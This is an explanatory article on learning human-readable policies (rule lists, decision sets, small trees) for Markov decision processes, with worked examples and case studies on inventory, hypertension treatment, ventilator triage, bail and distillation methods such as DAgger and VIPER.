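# Learning human-readable decision rules from Markov decision processes

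## What is a Markov decision process, and what counts as a readable rule for one?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It originated in operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it in fields such as ecology, telecommunications and healthcare. It is also the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a mapping from each state to an action, that collects as much reward as possible on average.

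The policy obtained by solving a Markov decision process is usually hard to read. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as a large, unstructured table that lists an action for every state and can run to millions of rows. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network usually takes its place, but it is no easier to read. This has led to interest in policies that consist of a few if-then rules or a small decision tree, which a person could read through, carry out by hand and object to.

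### States, actions, chance and reward

An MDP has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the rewards R(s, a, s′) for each such step. Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside. The state is the robot's square on a grid, and the actions are moves in the four compass directions. On every move, the robot has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. It must reach a machine that needs repair without hitting an obstacle.

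"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The modeller therefore has to include in the state anything from the past that affects the future.

A much smaller MDP illustrates the definitions. A run lasts at most three moves, each of them L or R. From the start, L leads to the left route, where R and then L gives a reward of 10. R leads to the right route, where R and then R gives a reward of 9. Any other move on either route ends the run with a reward of 0. Two features describe the state: side (start, left or right) and step (0, 1 or 2). There are five states with a choice of move. The transitions are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The Markov restriction requires the state to include side, because L on the last move gives 10 on the left route and 0 on the right, so step alone would not be enough to predict the reward.

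### Return, value and Q-value

The return is the total reward that a run collects. Modellers often discount it, which means multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ to the power k, for some number γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A small γ makes the decision-maker short-sighted. The two-route example has no discounting (γ = 1), so the return is 10, 9 or 0.

The value of a state under a policy π, written Vπ(s), is the expected return from following π from that state onwards. Suppose π is to flip a fair coin at every move. The coin produces L, R, L one time in eight and R, R, R one time in eight, so the value of the start is 10/8 + 9/8, or about 2.4.

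The Q-value Qπ(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. The same action can therefore have different Q-values under different policies. For example, the one-line policy "always R" plays R three times and earns 9. Under that policy, the Q-value of L at the start is 0, because going left and then playing R twice gets the last move wrong. If the player acts optimally after the first move, L is worth 10. A Q-value given without a named policy is for optimal play after the first action.

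Optimal Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the worth of an action now to the worth of the best action next:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards, averaged over the possible next states. The value of a state, V(s), is its largest Q-value, and an optimal policy picks an action with that Q-value.

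In the two-route example, solving these equations takes a few lines of arithmetic, starting from the end. At the last step on the left, L is worth 10 and R is worth 0. One step earlier, R leads to a state worth 10, so R is worth 10 too. The right route works the same way, with 9 in place of 10. At the start, then, L leads to a state worth 10 and R to a state worth 9.

| Side | Step | Q-value of L | Q-value of R | Optimal action |
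|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 10 | 9 | L |
| left | 1 | 0 | 10 | R |
| left | 2 | 10 | 0 | L |
| right | 1 | 0 | 9 | R |
| right | 2 | 0 | 9 | R |

The last column, read against the first two, is the optimal policy as a table.

### Value iteration

Most MDPs have no tidy end to work back from, since a run can return to a state it has already visited. Value iteration copes with this by turning the Bellman equation into an update and repeating it:

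1. Give every state a provisional value, say 0.
2. For each state, compute what every action would be worth if the provisional values were right, and keep the largest result as the state's new value.
3. Repeat the sweep until no value changes by more than some small threshold.
4. In each state, choose the action that looks best given the final values.

In the two-route example, each sweep uses the values from the previous sweep, so information about reward moves back one step per sweep. The first sweep sets the last state on the left to 10 and the last state on the right to 9. All other states stay at 0 because no other move gives an immediate reward. The second sweep carries the 10 and the 9 back to the states at step 1. The third sets the start to 10, the larger of the two values. The fourth changes nothing, so the procedure stops.

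With γ below 1 and finitely many states and actions, the values provably converge to the optimal ones from any starting guess. Value iteration also avoids trying policies one by one. Five states with two actions each allow 32 deterministic policies, but a hundred such states allow about 10³⁰. However, it must still visit every state, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with ten values each make ten billion states. Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, which are unknown in many problems. Reinforcement learning instead estimates values or improves a policy from experience.

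A solver is any procedure that produces a policy, such as value iteration, integer programming, tree search or training a neural network.

### Lists, sets and trees

A rule pairs a condition on the state's features with an action. The condition is usually one or more tests joined by "and", such as "side is left and step is 1". The three common formats differ in how they combine rules.

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the decision list as a way to represent true-or-false functions. It is a sequence of condition–value pairs, and the answer for a given input is the value attached to the earliest condition that holds. The last condition is always true, so there is always an answer. For a policy the values are actions. *BASIL* (2025), a method that evolves rule lists for reinforcement learning, uses the same scheme: check the rules from top to bottom, act on the first match,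 and use a fallback rule if nothing matches. The optimal policy of the two-route example fits in one line:

*If side is right, R; else if step is 1, R; else L.*

Rivest suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with its exceptions placed first. This keeps lists short but makes their lower lines harder to read than they look. "Else L" here means "L if the side is not right and the step is not 1", which the reader has to work out. That is easy with three lines but would be a burden with thirty, because the last line applies only when all the earlier conditions are false.

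Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, made this complaint about lists and proposed the decision set as the remedy. Its rules have no order and no "else", so each has to be right on its own. For the two-route example:

- If side is right, R.
- If side is left and step is 1, R.
- If side is start, L.
- If side is left and step is 2, L.

Each of these lines means the same thing in any order or on its own. However, the set needs six tests, while the list needs two. Making L the default action would shorten the set to "if side is right, R" and "if step is 1, R", but the reader would again have to work out the L cases by elimination.

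A decision tree policy is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. In the example, the first question is whether the side is right. If it is, the action is R. If not, the next question is whether the step is 1, and the answer determines whether the action is R or L. This tree is equivalent to the earlier list, because in a list one answer to each question leads directly to an action. In a general tree, both answers can lead to more questions.

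Lakkaraju and colleagues note that the three formats can express the same policies. But Rivest shows that a list whose conditions each use at most k tests can represent everything that a tree of depth k can, and some things that the tree cannot. So the choice of format affects how long a policy gets and how hard each piece is to read.

### When two rules apply, or none does

The rules "if side is right, R" and "if step is 2, L" both look sensible on their own, but they give different moves for the last step on the right route, where both apply. Neither rule covers the start or step 1 on the left. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, calls such a contradiction a conflict and such a gap a blind spot.

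In a decision list, the order resolves the conflict between the two rules, and the final "else" covers the states that neither rule matches. Let that "else" be R. With "if side is right, R" on top, the agent goes right, plays R twice more and earns 9. With "if step is 2, L" on top, it goes right, plays R, then plays L and earns 0. Swapping the two rules changes the action in only one of the five states, but it reduces the return from 9 to 0. Unlike a wrong label in ordinary classification, which spoils only one answer, a wrong action in an MDP can waste all the actions that came before it.

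The rules in a decision set have no order, so the designer must specify what happens when no rule covers a case or several do. Lakkaraju and colleagues include a default label for the first situation and a tie-breaking function for the second, and leave both to the user. *Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models* (Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, 2021), a survey of exact methods for learning such rules, mentions the option of simply declaring an overlap. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments on medical, school and bail data, the default or the tie-break gave the answer 14% to 22% of the time. In those cases a reader cannot trust a single rule in isolation, which was the point of using a set. Their learning method therefore penalises overlap between rules.

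Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, built both a strict and a loose version for video games. Their rules choose among learned skills, such as surfacing or shooting, and a neural network carries out the chosen skill. In the strict version, no two conditions may hold at once, so every choice traces back to exactly one rule. But the rules must then spell out every combination of circumstances, which is awkward when a submarine is low on oxygen and an enemy is close by. The loose version lets several conditions hold together and picks whichever of the matching skills has the highest learned Q-value. In the two-route conflict above, this tie-break would choose R, worth 9, over L, worth 0. In the games, though, a neural network estimates the Q-values, so people can read how the rules narrow the options, but not how the network makes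 the final choice.

A policy can have so many gaps that its rules never apply. One of Liu's abandoned designs admitted only rules that passed a high confidence threshold. The resulting policies looked rule-based but had 100% blind spots, so they ran entirely on the fallback.

A decision tree avoids both problems because each state follows exactly one path to one leaf. A leaf can still give an action that is not available in that state. Kinská and colleagues allow this, and their policy then picks at random among the available actions.

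### How much of the policy has to be written down

The list "if side is right, R; else if step is 1, R; else L" is optimal in all five states. But an optimal run from the start never enters the right route, so a player who begins there doesn't need the first rule. The shorter list "if step is 1, R; else L" also earns 10. It is wrong only at the last step on the right, which a player following it from the start never reaches. Removing the remaining test gives "always R", which earns 9.

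Kinská and colleagues also distinguish between a policy that is optimal from the initial state and one that is optimal from every state. In their robot example, an exact tree for the optimal policy has 33 nodes. Leaving out squares that the robot never reaches under that policy, along with similar reductions, cuts the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the probability of success to fall by up to 0.001 cuts it to five: go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down. A policy table can thus be huge even when only a small part of it matters. Omitting the other cases is safe only if the model is right about which states come up. If wind could push the two-route player onto the right route, for example, the rule about the right side would be useful again.

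### What "readable" means

There is no agreed measure of whether a policy is readable (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*). Most writers start from three terms in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which covers machine-learning models in general.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take it and an input and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton noted that this covers two different demands, because working out one answer can take far less effort than reading the entire model. For example, a full decision tree of depth 20 needs only 20 tests to reach an action, but it has more than a million leaves.

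Kohler and colleagues applied both demands to policies. As proxies that don't require human subjects, they used the time a computer takes to produce one action and the size of the whole policy in bytes. They first rewrite each policy as a plain program with every arithmetic step visible, because otherwise a policy can look like a single call to a "predict" function that hides all the work. Without this step, policies of the same type but very different sizes scored as almost equally readable, which contradicts user studies. Neither proxy measures whether the features mean anything to the reader.

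Decomposability is Lipton's term for a model in which each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation on its own. The test "step is 1" meets this standard, but a test on an anonymous or heavily processed feature does not, however short the rule. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, compares two trees that classify images of handwritten digits. Both have depth 3 and are equally easy to simulate. One used features with plain meanings, such as the width of the digit and its number of corners, and got 33% of its training images right. The other used the brightness of single pixels and got 50%, but nobody could say why it tested those pixels.

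*SPOT* (2025), a method for optimising tree policies, claims that, for trees of limited size, a person can follow the path by hand and each node is an understandable rule. The size limit matters because, as Lipton argued, rule-based systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Someone therefore still has to check the length and features of a rule-based policy before calling it readable.

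It also matters whether the rules are the policy itself. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes policies that are interpretable in themselves from surrogate models, which are readable approximations of an opaque policy that still chooses the actions. A surrogate can be perfectly simulatable and still, in some states, give a different action from the one the system takes.

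Lipton's remaining term, algorithmic transparency, refers to what people can prove about the learning algorithm. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but modern deep learning had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. Value iteration does well by this standard because it has a convergence proof. Other papers use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to the mathematical path from input to output, which is a property of the finished model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three terms as nested levels, so any simulatable model is also algorithmically transparent. Under that definition, a three-line policy would be algorithmically transparent regardless of how it was produced.

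A person can read and apply a policy without understanding how the solver chose it. For example, someone can follow "if side is right, R; else if step is 1, R; else L" correctly without knowing that the solver chose the first move by comparing values of 10 and 9.

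## When is the best policy already a short rule, and what does a short rule cost otherwise?

The short list for the two-route example was optimal, but finding that out required solving the problem. For some families of MDPs, there are proofs that an optimal policy has a simple form whatever the exact numbers are. The classic case comes from stock control.

### The (s, S) inventory rule

A shop checks its stock of a product at regular intervals and decides how much to order. Each order costs a fixed delivery fee K plus a price per unit. Storing leftover stock costs money, as does unmet demand, and demand is random. The state is the stock level and the action is the size of the order.

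In 1960 Herbert Scarf proved that an optimal policy for restocking inventory needs only two numbers per period, s and S. If stock is below s, the shop orders enough to bring it up to S. Otherwise, it orders nothing. *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* states that this holds when the ordering cost is a fixed charge plus a constant price per unit and the other costs in each period are convex (their graphs curve upwards). It also extends the result to an infinite number of periods, for which one fixed pair (s, S) is enough. According to *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory*, the cost curves needn't be smooth, as long as the expected cost of storage and shortages is convex.

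A one-period example shows where the threshold comes from. Let G(y) be the expected cost of having y units after any order arrives, including the price of the units, and let K be the fixed cost of placing an order. Suppose that G(y) = (y − 10)² and K = 16. G is lowest at 10 units, so any order should bring the stock up to S = 10. With 7 units in stock, doing nothing costs 9 and ordering costs 16, so the shop should wait. With 5 units, doing nothing costs 25, so it should order. The two options cost the same at 6 units, so the reorder threshold is s = 6. Because G falls steadily as stock rises to 10, ordering saves more than K at every level below 6 and at no level from 6 to 10. If G had two local minima instead, the shop might do best to wait with 4 units but order with 7, and no single threshold could express that policy.

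With several periods left, G also has to include future costs, which are no longer convex because of the fixed charge. Scarf used a weaker property called K-convexity. If a straight line through any two points on the graph is extended to the right, it may end up above the graph, but never by more than K. The graph can therefore have bumps, but once stock is above s, no dip further to the right is deep enough to cover the cost of a delivery. Scarf showed that if next period's cost curve has this property, so does this period's. It follows, working backwards from the last period, that every period has a threshold.

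The result depends on the form of the ordering cost. *On the Optimality of Generalized (s, S) Policies* covers suppliers whose price per additional unit falls as the order grows. The optimal rule then needs several pairs of numbers, and the proof holds only for certain demand distributions.

### When to replace a machine

Threshold rules for replacing a worn machine have a simpler proof. In each period, the owner either keeps the machine or replaces it. Suppose that:

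- running costs never fall as wear increases;
- a more worn machine is at least as likely as a less worn one to exceed any given level of wear next period;
- a replacement costs the same however worn the old machine is.

The expected total cost of replacing the machine is the same at every level of wear, because the new machine starts from zero wear. The expected total cost of keeping it rises with wear, provided that the value function (here, the lowest expected future cost) rises with wear. The two cost curves therefore cross at most once, and the crossing is the threshold for replacement. Value iteration shows that the condition on the value function holds. It starts with a cost of zero everywhere, and each sweep takes the smaller of a constant and a curve that never falls, so the result never falls either.

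The second condition fails for machines that often break down in their first weeks, because a slightly worn machine is less likely to break down than a new one. The best policy might still be a threshold, but this argument no longer proves it.

Textbooks give general conditions under which the best policy is monotone, meaning that the action only moves in one direction as the state gets worse. *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (Garcia, Steimle and colleagues, 2021) warns that these conditions can be hard to verify and often fail to some degree in practice. *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension* gives the same warning for clinical models.

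### Solvers that work on trees

A policy can also be short because few features matter to any one decision. Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt's *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction* introduced structured policy iteration, a solver that takes advantage of this. Ordinary policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy in every state and switching to a better action wherever one exists. The structured version does both steps on decision trees, so it never has to list the states.

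This requires a factored description of the problem. The modeller describes how each action affects each feature, and which other features that effect depends on, instead of listing all the transition probabilities in one huge table. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier et al., 2000) represents these probabilities and the rewards as small decision trees. The solver works out which current features affect later value, and puts all states that match on those features into one leaf.

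A simplified version of a factory problem common in this literature shows one update. Two parts earn 10 per period if they are connected and painted, 5 if they are connected but unpainted, and 0 otherwise. The starting value tree is the same as the reward tree, which has three leaves. The action "bolt" connects the parts with probability 0.9 if there are bolts, leaves connected parts connected and doesn't affect the paint. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of bolting is:

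| Situation | Reward now + discounted expected value |
|---|---|
| Connected, painted | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 |
| Connected, unpainted | 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 |
| Not connected, bolts, painted | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Not connected, bolts, unpainted | 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 5 = 4.05 |
| Not connected, no bolts | 0 |

The new tree has five leaves. If the factory had twenty more features irrelevant to joining or painting, there would be millions of states, but the tree would still have five leaves.

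If we add a second action, "glue", which works as well as "bolt" but needs glue, the value for unconnected parts depends on whether there are bolts *or* glue. A tree that tests one feature at a time has to test for bolts, then for glue, and repeat the paint test under both. It needs seven leaves for the same five values. *SPUDD* (Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues, 2013) identifies this duplication as the main weakness of trees. Its solver uses decision diagrams, in which several branches can lead to the same node, so identical subtrees are stored only once. On a factory problem with 10.6 million states, the tree for the optimal value function had 138,056 internal nodes and the diagram had 4,711. Both are tiny compared with the state space, but too large for a person to read.

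However, a policy can be simple even when its value tree is large. In the small factory, the value tree has seven leaves, but the policy is "bolt if there are bolts, otherwise glue". Hoey and colleagues' worst case has n true-or-false features and gives a reward only when all are true, and the optimal policy passes through all 2ⁿ states in the order of a binary counter. Every state has a different value, so a tree or diagram can't group any of them. But the policy only has to switch on the lowest feature that is off, which resets those below it, and a decision list of about n lines can express that.

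Structured policy iteration was designed to save computation, and any gain in readability is a by-product. According to *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), the number of leaves in the value tree determines how much computation the method needs, which led to approximations that limit the size of the tree. The exact method has no mechanism for keeping the policy short when the problem isn't simple.

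### The price of a monotone rule in hypertension treatment

When no theorem guarantees a simple optimum, a modeller can insist on a simple policy and accept the loss. Garcia and colleagues call this loss the price of interpretability:

PI = J(best policy of any kind) − J(best policy of the readable kind)

J is the expected return, averaged over starting states according to how likely each one is. Both terms refer to the best available policy, so the measure excludes return lost when a search fails to find that policy.

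A study of blood-pressure treatment uses monotone policies as its readable kind. Given a ranking of health states by severity and treatments by strength, a monotone policy never gives a sicker patient a weaker treatment. The study also proposes a looser version, the class-ordered monotone policy, which applies the ranking to groups. It groups treatments by number of drugs, so a doctor may switch a sicker patient to a milder drug but may not reduce the number of drugs.

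Under a monotone policy, the choice of action in one state limits the choice in others. An ordinary MDP has no such limits, which is why value iteration can handle each state separately. Suppose it is best to give a drug to healthy patients but not to stroke survivors. A monotone policy that treats the healthy patients has to treat the survivors too, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many patients there are of each kind. Garcia and colleagues prove that the best monotone policy in general depends on the distribution of starting states, while the unrestricted optimum does not.

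Their model has six states for living patients and 196 treatments, which allows about 85 billion monotone policies for a single year. Trying them all is possible in principle but impractical, so they use integer programming, with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of state and treatment and constraints that enforce the ranking.

The model covers ten years of treatment. Its reward is quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, years of life weighted by their quality) minus a small penalty for the burden of taking each drug. The patients are 4,590 people from a US health survey, who represent 66.5 million adults aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart disease or stroke. Compared with the 2017 US clinical guidelines, the unrestricted policy gained 3,262 QALYs per 100,000 patients. The monotone policy gained 3,246.5, and the class-ordered policy gained very slightly more than that. Requiring the policy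 to be monotone therefore lost about 15.5 QALYs per 100,000 people, or roughly 80 minutes of healthy life each.

One of their patient profiles, a 45-year-old with mildly raised blood pressure, shows the benefit of a monotone policy. The unrestricted policy prescribes one drug while the patient is healthy and stops it after a heart attack or stroke, because in the model the drug then adds less to expected QALYs than its burden takes away. Few doctors would accept a rule that withdraws treatment when the patient gets sicker. The monotone policy keeps the patient on the drug throughout, and the two policies differ by less than 0.0001 QALYs.

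The loss is so small partly because everyone in the study starts out healthy. The restriction matters mostly after a heart attack or stroke, and most patients never reach those states. In a sensitivity analysis on a smaller group of patients, the loss from the monotone policy was 18 QALYs per 100,000 with the usual healthy start and 129 with the starting weight spread evenly over all states. The loss also depends on how treatments are ranked. When Garcia and colleagues ranked drugs by their effect on diastolic pressure, which the model's risk formula does not use, the loss rose to 71 for the monotone policy but only to about 20 for the class-ordered policy.

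A monotone policy for blood pressure is predictable in one respect, but it isn't necessarily short, and the study computes a separate one for each patient record. Its small loss therefore doesn't show that a short rule would also lose little. The guidelines are much closer to a rule that a doctor could memorise, since they depend on a few blood-pressure limits and a risk score. By the same measure, they lose 3,262 QALYs per 100,000, about 200 times as many as the monotone policy, even though Garcia and colleagues let an optimiser choose the drug types. This comparison favours the optimised policies because they are scored on the same model they were optimised for. It also doesn't show how well the best short rule for the whole population would do.

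### The price of a small tree in ventilator triage

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) studies short rules for deciding who should get a ventilator when a hospital has too few. It allows only policies that consist of one small decision tree for each decision time.

As with monotone policies, the best tree policy can depend on the distribution of starting states. It can also depend on a patient's history, even though the process is Markov. A leaf groups several states together, so the tree discards some information about the current state, which the patient's history can help recover. Finding the best tree is NP-hard even with a single decision, so no known method is fast on all large instances.

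One shortcut is to solve the MDP without restrictions and then fit a tree to each period's decisions. The flaw is that an action may be optimal only if the later decisions are optimal too, and the later trees will sometimes get those wrong. Grand-Clément and colleagues instead build the restriction into value iteration:

1. Start with the last decision and find the tree with the lowest total cost.
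2. Compute what each state is worth if that tree, mistakes included, makes the last decision.
3. Go back one period, find the best tree given those values, and repeat until the first decision.

The method is not guaranteed to find the best tree policy. When it picks a tree, the states that earlier decisions will lead to are still unknown, so it gives all states equal weight. It also doesn't use history, because a rule that depends on history would be impractical on a ward.

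The data came from 807 COVID-19 patients whom a hospital system in the Bronx put on ventilators between March and May 2020. The hospitals never ran out, and 543 of the patients died anyway. Grand-Clément and colleagues simulated shortages by resampling these patients, and assumed in their main results that 99% of those refused a ventilator would die. Staff decide at intubation and again after 48 and 120 hours. These are the average deaths with 180 ventilators:

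| Policy | Deaths | Deaths above 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree policy | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Unrestricted MDP policy | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The tree policy uses only the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, and fits in one sentence: when ventilators are short, exclude patients who score 11 or more at intubation, or 10 or more at a later check. It achieves about 60% of the unrestricted policy's improvement over the state guidelines. This particular tree results in 5.6 more deaths than the unrestricted policy, though a better search might find a tree that narrows the gap.

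The New York guidelines are also a set of small trees based on the SOFA score, yet they barely beat first come, first served. More than 40% of the patients they excluded at intubation would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% if patients had been excluded at random. Here, the choice between the two readable rules mattered more than the choice between the better one and the unrestricted policy.

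Adding more patient information didn't help either. Trees that also used other illnesses and demographics did about as well as the simple one, and a tree that used SOFA and age did worse. The unrestricted policies with extra features also did worse than the one based on SOFA alone. Grand-Clément and colleagues attribute this to limited data, because adding features leaves fewer patients in each state for estimating the transition probabilities. An "optimal" policy is optimal only for the estimated model, so the true loss from using a simple rule can be smaller than the estimated loss. We can't tell how much smaller from the simulation, since it draws on the same 807 patients that the model was fitted to.

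### Rule lists for bail and asthma

*Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes* (Lakkaraju and Rudin, 2016) also uses an MDP to produce medical rules, but the MDP describes how the rule list is built. Its states are partly written rule lists and each action adds the next rule, whereas in the hypertension and ventilator studies the states are a patient's conditions and the actions are treatments. One run through the MDP, from an empty list to the final "else", produces the finished decision list. Each patient or defendant gets a single decision, so there are no later steps to plan for.

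Their objective rewards good outcomes and penalises two kinds of cost:

maximise λ₁ · (average outcome) − λ₂ · (average cost of assessment) − λ₃ · (average cost of treatment)

The λs are weights. The cost of assessment covers everything that must be learned about a person before a rule applies. Someone who reaches the fifth rule has already been checked against the first four, so every feature in those rules counts too. This pushes expensive tests towards the end of the list and keeps the list short.

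Estimating the average outcome is difficult because the data include only what happened under the treatment each person received. Lakkaraju and Rudin combine a model that predicts outcomes with a model of how judges or doctors chose treatments. The combined estimate is correct on average if either model is right.

The search over possible lists uses UCT, a method from game-playing programs that builds a tree of options and mostly explores branches that have done well or that it has rarely tried. The search also computes an upper limit on the final score of every unfinished list by assuming that everyone not yet covered gets the best possible treatment with no further costs. If that limit is below the score of a complete list already found, the search drops the branch.

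The tests used data on about 86,000 bail decisions and 60,000 asthma patients, with outcomes scored from 0 to 100. One baseline was an earlier rule-list method from *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (2015), which looks for the cheapest list among those with the best outcome, so it never accepts a worse outcome to lower the cost. Another was outcome weighted learning, which uses every feature and doesn't produce rules.

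| Method | Bail: outcome | Assessment cost | Rules | Asthma: outcome | Assessment cost | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Rudin | 79.2 | 8.9 | 7 | 74.4 | 13.9 | 6 |
| Same, ignoring costs | 81.7 | 14.0 | 10 | 79.4 | 18.3 | 9 |
| Earlier rule lists | 77.6 | 14.5 | 9 | 71.9 | 18.6 | 8 |
| Outcome weighted learning | 72.9 | 28 | – | 71.0 | 25 | – |
| Judges and doctors | 69.4 | – | – | 68.3 | – | – |

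The short lists beat the method without rules, so there is no sign here that readability itself hurts performance. Penalizing cost did lower performance, by 2.5 points for bail and 5 for asthma. With those penalties, only 8% of asthma patients needed the most expensive test, which appears in the last rule before the default.

The lists' lead over judges and doctors is less certain than it looks. Lakkaraju and Rudin scored the human decisions by their actual outcomes, but when a list chose a different treatment from the one in the records, they scored it by their outcome model's prediction. If judges responded to something in the courtroom that the data don't record, those predictions could be wrong in a way that favours the list.

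Readers can at least see what they would be agreeing to. The first bail rule unconditionally releases women who have a minor charge and no previous offences, and no rule in the list does the same for men. A court would probably want to discuss that difference before adopting the list.

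## How can rules be extracted from a policy that has already been computed?

One shortcut in the ventilator study was to solve the MDP without restrictions and then fit a tree to the resulting decisions. This approach is called distillation. A simple policy, the student, learns to imitate a complex policy, the teacher, from examples of the teacher's actions. The teacher can be a table from value iteration or a neural network, because the student is trained only on its outputs. The student's fidelity is how often it chooses the same action as the teacher.

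Distillation is popular partly because rules are hard to train by reinforcement learning. Neural networks improve through many tiny adjustments, but a small change to a rule usually either has no effect or switches the policy to a different action. Distillation can instead use programs that fit trees and rules to labelled examples, which have existed for decades. However, these programs fit the rules to match the original policy, which doesn't guarantee a high return.

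### Why plain copying can fail

The simplest kind of distillation treats the problem as ordinary classification. It runs the teacher policy, records each state visited and the action taken there, and looks for the tree that predicts the most actions correctly.

Suppose the student in the two-route example can only play "always L" or "always R". The teacher plays L at the start, R at step 1 on the left and L at step 2. "Always L" matches two of these three choices, so copying the teacher produces "always L". That student goes left, plays L instead of R at step 1, and earns 0, while "always R" would have earned 9.

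One problem is that classification counts all mistakes equally, although here the wrong action at the start lowers the return by 1 and a wrong action on the left route lowers it by 10. Another is that the examples come from the teacher's run instead of the student's. "Always L" is marked correct at step 2 on the left, but its own run ends before that step.

The mismatch between the two sets of states gets worse as runs get longer. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) consider tasks with T steps and a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. If the student errs in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, its total cost can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. This is because a first mistake at any of the T steps can take the student to states that the examples don't cover, where it may keep making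 mistakes for the rest of the run. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, out of a possible 100. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains the student on the states that it actually visits:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a student on them.
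2. Run the student and record the states it visits.
3. Look up the teacher's action in each of those states and add these pairs to the examples.
4. Train a new student on all the examples so far, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the student that does best in validation.

Step 3 requires a teacher that can give an action for any state, which is a burden for a human expert but easy for a computed policy. In early rounds, the teacher can make some of the moves, so that a poor student doesn't fill the dataset with states that better students will never visit.

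With DAgger, the student's extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is its error rate on the states it visits itself. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher plays the rest of the run. When the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 2, the bound is 0.2, compared with 10 for plain copying. But if one mistake can ruin every later step, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's bound is then no better than that for plain copying.

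In the two-route example, one mistake does ruin the run, and DAgger doesn't help. "Always L" visits the start and step 1 on the left, where the teacher's actions are L and R, so each round adds one L and one R to the examples. L led by 2 to 1 after the teacher's run, so it leads by 3 to 2 after the first round, 4 to 3 after the second, and so on. DAgger therefore never switches to "always R".

### VIPER

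In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the teacher's Q-values as well as its actions. Each example gets a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each example by the difference in value between the best and worst actions in its state s. If all actions are about equally good, the weight is close to 0 and a mistake there hardly counts. In each round, VIPER draws a training set from all the examples collected so far, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It fits a tree with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, and then runs the tree to collect more states.

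These are the weights for the teacher's run in the two-route example:

| State | Teacher's action | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| start | L | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| left, step 1 | R | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| left, step 2 | L | 10 − 0 = 10 |

L has a total weight of 11 and R has 10, so the first student is still "always L". Its run visits the start and step 1 on the left, which adds 1 to L and 10 to R. R now has 20 and L has 12, so the next student is "always R", which earns 9. That student's run adds another 1 to L and 18 to R, so the student remains "always R". Using weights alone, or adding the student's states without weights, would have left the student earning 0.

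Bastani and colleagues use a similar example to prove how far the two ways of scoring can differ. The teacher walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to reach a reward of T. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at the turn, so counting mistakes favours it, but it misses the reward and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but a loss based on Q-values favours it because it reaches a reward slightly smaller than T at the other end.

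VIPER was tested on the video game Pong, with a few numbers describing the ball and paddle as input instead of the screen image. The teacher was a neural network that won every game 21–0. To match that score, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes and DAgger needed one with 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took a tree with three nodes, one for a test and two for actions. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the teacher's 4,189.

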